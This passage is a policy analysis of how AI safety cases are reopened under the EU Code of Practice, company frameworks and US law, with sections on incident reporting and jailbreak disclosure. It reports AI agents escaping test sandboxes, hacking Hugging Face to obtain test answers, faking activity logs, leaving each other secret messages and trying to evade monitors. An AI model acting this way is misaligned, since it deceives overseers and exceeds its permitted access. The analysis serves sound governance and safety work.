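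Such a test can only include the training methods that researchers know about. If somebody later finds a much better way to make gpt-oss dangerous, the finding will undercut OpenAI's case. A review could still warn likely victims and change what OpenAI releases next, but it could not withdraw the model. No fix can end the losses, so *L* in the calculation covers all the harm that people might do with the model for as long as it is useful to them. A company can postpone the decision about a closed model until *p* reaches 4%, but it has to decide about an open model before release, when *p* is hardest to estimate.

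Releasing a model's weights also permanently changes the baseline for every other model. Once attackers have an open model with a certain ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a closed model gives them no added capability. The closed model's developer can then reasonably argue that suspending it would achieve little, and that argument will still hold after every closed model has better safeguards.

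## What do company policies and the law say must trigger a review?

A review takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even for a doubtful finding, but few rules require one. The clearest is in the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, which is binding. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

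### The EU rule

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires an update if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". It gives five examples of such grounds:

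- A condition that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially, or will.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- The tests may no longer reflect the real world, testing methods have improved materially, or something else suggests that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

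The rule applies when the justification has failed, even if no one has found a danger, so an undercutting defeater is enough. If the developer of Model M learns that the model's hacking tests stopped after two minutes, it must make an update even if M has done no harm.

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to describe in advance the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's scheming case lacked this description. M's developer might write "outsiders find a universal jailbreak that also gets past our monitoring" or "a repair takes longer than a week". An official could check either one without relying on the developer's judgement. But the developer chooses its own conditions, and a vague one, such as "our safeguards prove inadequate", adds nothing to the general rule. Since Model Reports go to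 the AI Office and not to the public, outsiders can't tell which developers have written useful conditions.

When a developer updates the report, Measure 1.2 requires it to identify and analyse the risks again, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. The developer may keep any part of the old assessment that is still sound. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

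For weaker doubts, the same chapter requires continuous monitoring and light testing, followed by a broader or deeper assessment if the results warrant one. A developer can therefore begin with a small inquiry and move to a full reassessment once it has reasonable grounds. This fits the low threshold for review that the cost calculation supported, but the Code does not specify how much doubt should trigger the small inquiry.

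The developer should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds, but the Code does not define what is reasonable. Once the developer confirms that the update is complete, it has five business days to give the AI Office the new report. Serious incidents, by comparison, have reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. The Code is also stricter about planned changes. If a new tool would materially change what M can do, the developer has to complete the reassessment before customers get the tool.

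For its most capable models, a developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip this update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment.

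The exception for unchanged models is risky for a control argument, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. The developer would still have to act if it had reasonable grounds to doubt the case, but no regular update would require it to look for such grounds.

### Applying the rule to Model M

The table applies the Code's five examples to three findings about M.

| Ground for an update | A universal jailbreak | Hacking tests that ended too early | An internal sign that M recognises tests |
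|---|---|---|---|
| A listed condition has come about | Yes, if the developer listed it | Unlikely, since developers rarely foresee their own mistakes | Yes, if the developer listed it |
| The model has changed | No | No, only the developer's knowledge of it has | No, only the developer's knowledge of it has |
| Its use has changed | Only if misuse becomes common | No | No |
| An incident or near miss has occurred | Only if someone uses the jailbreak to do harm, or nearly does | Not by itself | Not by itself |
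| The assessment is inaccurate | Yes, if the safeguards are much weaker than the report assumed | Yes, if longer tests could change the result | Yes, if the sign is credible |

Most findings that undermine a safety case fall into the category of inaccurate assessments, and the developer then has to decide whether the inaccuracy is material.

For a jailbreak, this depends on the safety margin. The Code requires developers to allow for safeguards that people circumvent and for tests that underestimate a model. A narrow jailbreak may fall within that margin, and Anthropic could have argued this about the Amazon researchers' technique. But several small findings can together use up the margin. In the earlier example, claim B required M's classifiers to stop 98% of dangerous requests, and one narrow jailbreak lowered the figure to about 98.5%. If none were repaired, a second narrow jailbreak,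 for a different kind of request, would lower it to just over 98%, and a third to about 97.5%. Claim B would then be false, but a developer that considered each jailbreak separately could dismiss all three as immaterial. Measure 7.6 is about the justification as a whole, so the sensible reading is that findings add up, but this is not explicit in the text.

The wording on improved testing methods could apply to models whose safeguards nobody has broken, such as those released before AISI developed its stronger attack method. But testing methods improve constantly, and if every improvement triggered a review, developers would never finish reassessing their models.

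Interpretability findings are the hardest to classify. If M attacked far more often when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, the developer would clearly have reasonable grounds. If the researchers had only found a pattern that appears during tests, a smaller inquiry would probably be enough. A developer can also avoid having such grounds by never studying the model's internals. The Code's examples of monitoring after release include examining hidden chains of thought, but not interpretability.

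### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still listed it as current. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

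- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than any it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days.

In both cases, only a new model that is more powerful or more dangerous triggers an off-cycle update. Evidence that an existing analysis is wrong does not require one, however serious it is.

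A finding could therefore go about seven months without a formal response. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may leave out a finding that arrives just after that date, and the next report may be six months away. In the cost example from the previous section, a finding with a 1% chance of defeating the case carries an expected loss of $0.5 million a day. Over seven months without action, that would exceed $100 million, five times the cost of suspending the model for ten days. Anthropic is free to act sooner, and the policy has stated since version 3.1 that the company may pause development or deployment even when no rule requires it.

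Firm deadlines can also lead to rushed work. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It argued that the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing. A deadline for starting a review would rush the work less than a deadline for finishing one, but the current policy sets neither for reviews of new evidence.

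Several other clauses partly fill the gap. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such disclosure. In its August report, Anthropic revealed that classifiers against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its verdict from February. The disclosure was candid, but the policy allowed Anthropic to wait for the scheduled report to make it.

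In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also review decisions it made between reports to use models internally, and consider whether they still look reasonable in light of new information. This is close to reopening a safety case, but no similar clause covers decisions to release a model to the public.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers get a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. Reviewers can expose a weak argument, as METR did in October, but the policy does not require Anthropic to change anything in response. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, which Anthropic must investigate promptly, but a safety case can fail without a breach.

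Anthropic's August report lists limitations of its argument about misalignment. For example, relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. If they were given measurable thresholds, such limitations could serve as the conditions that Measure 7.2 requires. The policy does not require Anthropic to reopen the analysis if one of them turns out to be real.

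Anthropic has done more than its policy requires. It corrected its Mythos Preview assessment after three days and published separate analyses of the cybersecurity incidents in September and October. But outsiders can't count on the same response next time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". It also argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

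### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is closer to the EU rule in one respect, because OpenAI commits to reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. It also commits to checking that evidence. A credible jailbreak would trigger this review, but a flaw in a capability test might not, because the clause concerns safeguards. The framework also applies again to an existing model if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys the model, for instance by releasing its weights, so that the earlier reports no longer fit.

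As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for further risk assessment mainly when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. For models that need a safety case, the company also plans to update the case after release, using red-teaming and revised ideas about possible threats. The framework does not set a deadline for these updates or identify a finding that would make one compulsory.

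Developers often revise their policies, so either company may have changed these clauses since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. All three companies have signed the EU Code, so Measure 7.6 applies to the models they offer in the EU, regardless of what their own policies leave out.

### Who can force a review inside a company

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if marginal risk is a major part of the decision to go ahead. This is a useful check, because every developer can make an argument from marginal risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to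 demand an outside review of a Risk Report. This is the closest the policy comes to letting anyone force a reopening against the executives' wishes, but the executives still decide what to do after the review.

The EU Code relies on separating roles. A developer can comply by making a board committee responsible for oversight and having an executive who does not run research or products monitor the risk process. This executive has less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a head of product would. The Code does not explicitly give the committee or this executive the power to suspend a model.

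Executives can also act when no rule compels them. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Models already in use stayed available.

### What the European Commission can do

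The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and request that the developer comply with the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a possible systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026).

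The Commission can therefore put pressure on a developer that ignores Measure 7.6, but it will usually know less than the developer and start later. For example, it can require a developer to add safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, whereas the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds. The Commission can also restrict a model only within the EU market.

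The first major test may come soon. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Even if they are right, a break-in during research could still oblige a developer to update the report on a related model that it sells, because Measure 7.6 covers incidents and near misses involving "the model or a similar model".

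### What US authorities can do

In June 2026, the US government had no dedicated procedure for reopening an AI safety case, and it restricted Fable 5 through an order under export law. No public standard specified what finding would justify the order, how quickly the government had to review it, or what Anthropic had to show to have it lifted.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain what would trigger an update, but each company chooses its own criteria. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each failure to follow its framework, so a voluntary promise to review new evidence could become enforceable if the company includes it there. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the fines do not necessarily apply to that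 policy.

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan congressional bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited a case in which OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Because the test is what a system can do rather than whether its safety case has failed, officials could apply it to a dangerous model whose safeguards work well, while a serious mistake in a less capable model's assessment might not count. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including California's.

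The White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Auditors might well find that a safety case has failed, but under a voluntary accord the company would still decide how to respond.

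### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to be imminent, and quotes critics who objected to letting technology companies dictate "acceptable body counts".

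The bar in Anthropic's draft would rule out some worthwhile suspensions. In the previous section's example, suspension was justified once the chance of a $500 million loss exceeded 4%. Under the draft, officials could not block the model even if they were certain of the loss, unless the casualties also passed the limit. The requirement that the danger be imminent could delay action further, because officials often can't tell how soon someone will exploit a weakness. A high bar makes some sense for a power to shut down a product that hundreds of millions of people use, especially after an order that came without an explanation. But a law could set a much lower bar for ordering a review.

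In an essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five broader principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier of AI. The proposals include a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but these two would apply mainly to future models. Embedded evaluators could do more for models already in use, because they might see evidence against a safety case before it became public. Anthropic already hosts some voluntarily, but to force a review, evaluators would need a right to demand one as well as access to the company.

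David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a rule modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost the company little.

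Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, and the leaders of competing companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support does not rule out self-interest, since leading companies may share an interest in slowing down newcomers. The October draft is better evidence of self-interest than the November essay, because it would limit the government's power to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June. Lawmakers can test each proposal by asking whether it would have made Anthropic review its own models sooner.

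None of this is likely to become law quickly. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature.

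### The rules compared

The table lists the rules in force and how the US government acted in June. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries refer to the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Regime | What triggers a review | Deadline | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined | A "reasonable amount of time"; also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer | The AI Office gets the report; the developer publishes a summary only where this helps to manage the risk |
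| EU AI Act, enforcement | The Commission's doubts about compliance or systemic risk | None fixed | The Commission | Confidentiality rules protect company information |
| Anthropic's policy | The calendar, or a more capable or riskier model | Every three to six months; 30 days for some internal models | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust if marginal risk is central | A report with redactions |
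| OpenAI's framework | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working, or a significant change in deployment | None fixed | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Results for major launches, with no specific promise to publish a later review |
| Google DeepMind's framework | New capabilities in a later version, red-teaming or revised threat models | None fixed | The company's governance bodies | No specific promise to publish a later review |
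| California's SB 53 | Criteria that each company writes for itself | A yearly review of the framework | The developer | The framework, and any material change within 30 days |
| US government, June 2026 | No set trigger | None fixed | The Commerce Secretary, using export law | No duty to publish; the order came out through the press |

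## How does new evidence reach those who can reopen the case?

Neither a developer nor a regulator can reopen a safety case over a finding it never hears about. New evidence can come from the developer's monitoring, outside researchers, official incident reports, or evaluators and staff inside the company. A finding can go unreported if the person who notices it doesn't realise it matters or has signed an agreement not to tell anyone else.

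### The developer's own monitoring

A developer sees much more of its model's behaviour than anyone else. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to monitor released models, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs updating. The methods it suggests include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

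In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had early signs of trouble but did not prevent its AI agents from breaking into another company. It was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), with the usual cyber classifiers off. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how agents built on the two models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible. CyberScoop, summarising OpenAI's later technical report, wrote that the underlying behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in.

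Hugging Face detected the attack itself, but other victims have not. When Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, two of the three said they had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore miss some incidents.

A developer that looks for incidents may find more than it can handle. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to get past monitors. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and Axios' unnamed sources thought the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

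The figure covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the incidents come from exercises in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. It also depends on the amount of testing, since a company that runs 400,000 tests and finds a problem in 5% of them has 20,000 incidents. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where the model could not complete the task any other way. So the total is poor evidence of how often models cause trouble for customers, but it does mean companies need a good way to sort incidents. At half an hour each, reading 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours, or about five people's work for a year.

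For a safety case, the first example of a new behaviour usually matters more than the thousandth example of a known one. Arnold and Llerena similarly think reports to government should concentrate on information that is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or reveals a failure of safeguards.

### Outside researchers

A researcher who jailbreaks a model may have nowhere to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares what the main developers offered in August for reporting jailbreaks.

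| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for hacking | An open programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform | No payment and no non-disclosure agreement (NDA); researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bug bounty, for accepted applicants | An NDA that forbids disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
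| OpenAI, for the same weapons | A bug bounty, for accepted applicants | An NDA that covers all prompts, outputs and findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of a response |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No stated process |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Its security programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, and both authors work on testing models, so they have an interest in better reporting channels. But they also say a company might prefer silence because a record of a known danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. The same fear could discourage a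 developer from recording a jailbreak as evidence against a claim in its safety case.

Google argues instead that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about fixes, it would still need the reports to know whether its claims about safeguards are true.

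Anthropic's HackerOne programme is the most open of these channels because anyone can submit a finding and researchers can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to the pressure that followed the Fable 5 shutdown, since the risk from biological weapons is hardly less severe. Anthropic also promised to join a federal clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities that a June executive order had established.

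Researchers also face legal risk. Trying to get dangerous answers out of a model breaches most developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company's security programme excludes them. The EU's Code of Practice prohibits legal or technical retaliation against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, if they meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. A developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The protection appears to cover only evaluators whom the developer has chosen and given access, so someone who finds a jailbreak without such access may not be protected. California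 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### When one flaw affects several companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who reports it under an NDA may not be allowed to warn the other companies, because the agreements are unclear about this. In the Model M example, claim D (that the company fixes new jailbreaks within days) depends on the company hearing about them promptly. The universal jailbreak described earlier let 55 dangerous requests succeed during a five-day repair. If M's developer learned of it three weeks after a competitor did, about 280 would succeed before the repair was finished, even though the repair itself still took only five days.

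Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often people jailbreak each model and how long repairs take. These statistics would help anyone checking a claim like D, which otherwise depends on the developer's own records.

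The proposed clearinghouse copies a system that software companies already use. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it still depends on AI companies choosing to respond. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share such information, though the public can't tell how much they use it. The clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

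### Official incident reports

Developers must report some incidents to governments, either by law or under a code they have signed. The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm, while the American state laws have one deadline for ordinary cases and a shorter one for emergencies. The New York entries come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

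| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
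| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Both state laws | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |

In the EU, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved only once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. This risk assessment ties incident reporting to the safety case.

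New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has happened or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. A company that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million in California. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Serious findings that nobody has to report

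California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
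- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. Only the last kind can qualify for reporting before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged, and the developer has to establish several disputed facts first. In California, developers send these reports to the Office of Emergency Services. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's break-in fell below the law's threshold.

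When Arnold and Llerena examined the hack in July, they thought it might meet parts of the fourth definition, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it emerged only after the official had ruled the hack out. Arnold and Llerena had raised this problem, objecting that a company may need an investigation to find out whether it has to report the event that would prompt that investigation. Even with evidence of deception, the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would probably have been the hardest to meet.

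The EU rule looks easier to apply to this case because it covers cyberattacks without requiring deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the break-in happened during a test, so the AI Act's disputed research exemption could matter here too.

Neither approach covers findings that undermine a safety case without harming anyone. If a tester demonstrates a universal jailbreak of M and tells only the developer, or an engineer discovers that M's hacking tests stopped after two minutes, no serious incident has occurred. In the EU, either finding could still reach the AI Office through an updated Model Report, which has no fixed deadline. California's incident rules would not require the developer to tell anyone.

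### Near misses

The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report, but the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident. Incident reports include near misses only as background, when the developer finds a pattern that may be connected to a serious incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, in line with safety research in other fields. According to the paper, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

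Near misses are valuable evidence because they are more common than disasters. Suppose one in 200 failures of M's safeguards leads to serious harm. After 50 failures, there is a 78% chance that no serious harm has occurred (0.995^50 ≈ 0.78), so an authority that receives only reports of serious incidents will probably not know about any of them. The 50 near misses might be enough to defeat claim B or C.

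But the numbers in the Axios report suggest that full reports on every near miss would overwhelm the authorities. Arnold and Llerena suggest lighter duties for a wider range of events. Companies could combine and anonymise minor incidents in periodic reports. For urgent incidents, they could send a short notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena also warn against tying the duty to report to a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum requirements for those assessments, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting by assessing less.

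After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), also concluded that the state needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Little is known about how many reports governments have received. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the California Office of Emergency Services does not have to submit its first yearly summary until 1 January 2027. That summary will combine and anonymise the incidents. If it lists very few incidents, the reason could as easily be the high reporting threshold as good safety.

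### Evaluators and staff inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can see evidence that would never appear in an incident report. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

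OpenAI followed in November by reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

An investigation's agreed scope can matter as much as the right to publish. For their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood an 18-day window, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could describe what the agents did, but someone reviewing OpenAI's safety case would also need to know why two months of warning had not been enough. An embedded evaluator with broad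 access might have noticed the May activity at the time.

Redactions matter less if the evaluator can still publish a conclusion. Outsiders could not check the withheld examples supporting METR's October criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but they learned that the evidence existed.

A government evaluator that runs its own tests depends less on the company's permission. According to Axios, AISI discovered the attack while testing Mythos 5 and, within about a week, had publicly documented 19 actions by that model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

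Employees may know about a flaw before any evaluator does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and generally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

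An engineer who finds a broken evaluation may not meet the test of "specific and substantial danger", because the flaw shows only that the company doesn't know how dangerous the model is. The engineer may have a better argument under the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk if the company continues to publish a conclusion that it knows rests on the broken evaluation. The original publication would probably have been lawful, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

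### What a usable report contains

A finding can reach the right person and still be too vague to act on. California requires four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four for New York, where the new oversight office can require more by regulation. The EU requires nine, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis with the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. None of these lists includes how often the failure occurs or which safety claim it affects.

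For a jailbreak of M, a reviewer would need at least the following.

| Item | Example | Use in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The public release of M from 3 March | Identifies which safety case is in question |
| Safeguard version | Classifier release 12, with monitoring on | Establishes whether a later patch has changed the result |
| Method | One added text, tried on 20 kinds of dangerous request | Lets someone else repeat the test and judge how broad the technique is |
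| Success rate | 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 1 of 100 without the added text | Allows a comparison with the threshold in the claim |
| Claim affected | B is false if enough attackers use the technique; C is untested | Tells the reviewer where to start tracing the damage |

The safeguard version is easy to overlook. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned with a new classifier, so a jailbreak that worked in June is poor evidence about the model in July. Outside researchers usually can't see which classifier is running, so they should record the exact time of each attempt, and the developer can then look up the version in its logs. The developer can also use the logs to confirm which model answered, which matters for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 answers instead when a classifier blocks a request.

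A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 30%, while 90 in 100 indicate a rate between roughly 82% and 95%. The report should also include the failures, because a researcher who tried 500 prompts and sent in the three that worked has found something different from one whose first three prompts all worked.

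A report of a broken evaluation should give the share of results that the error affected, which is the equivalent of a success rate. For example, AISI's note that 153 of 200 runs of Opus 4.8 had reached a length limit lets a reader see how much of the evidence is in doubt. The report should also list the other models given the same test. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena would want to know how secure the sandbox was, what incentives the task gave the models, how the models differed from those on sale, and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. The answers would help a reviewer decide whether the incident affects only the testing environment or also a claim about the product.

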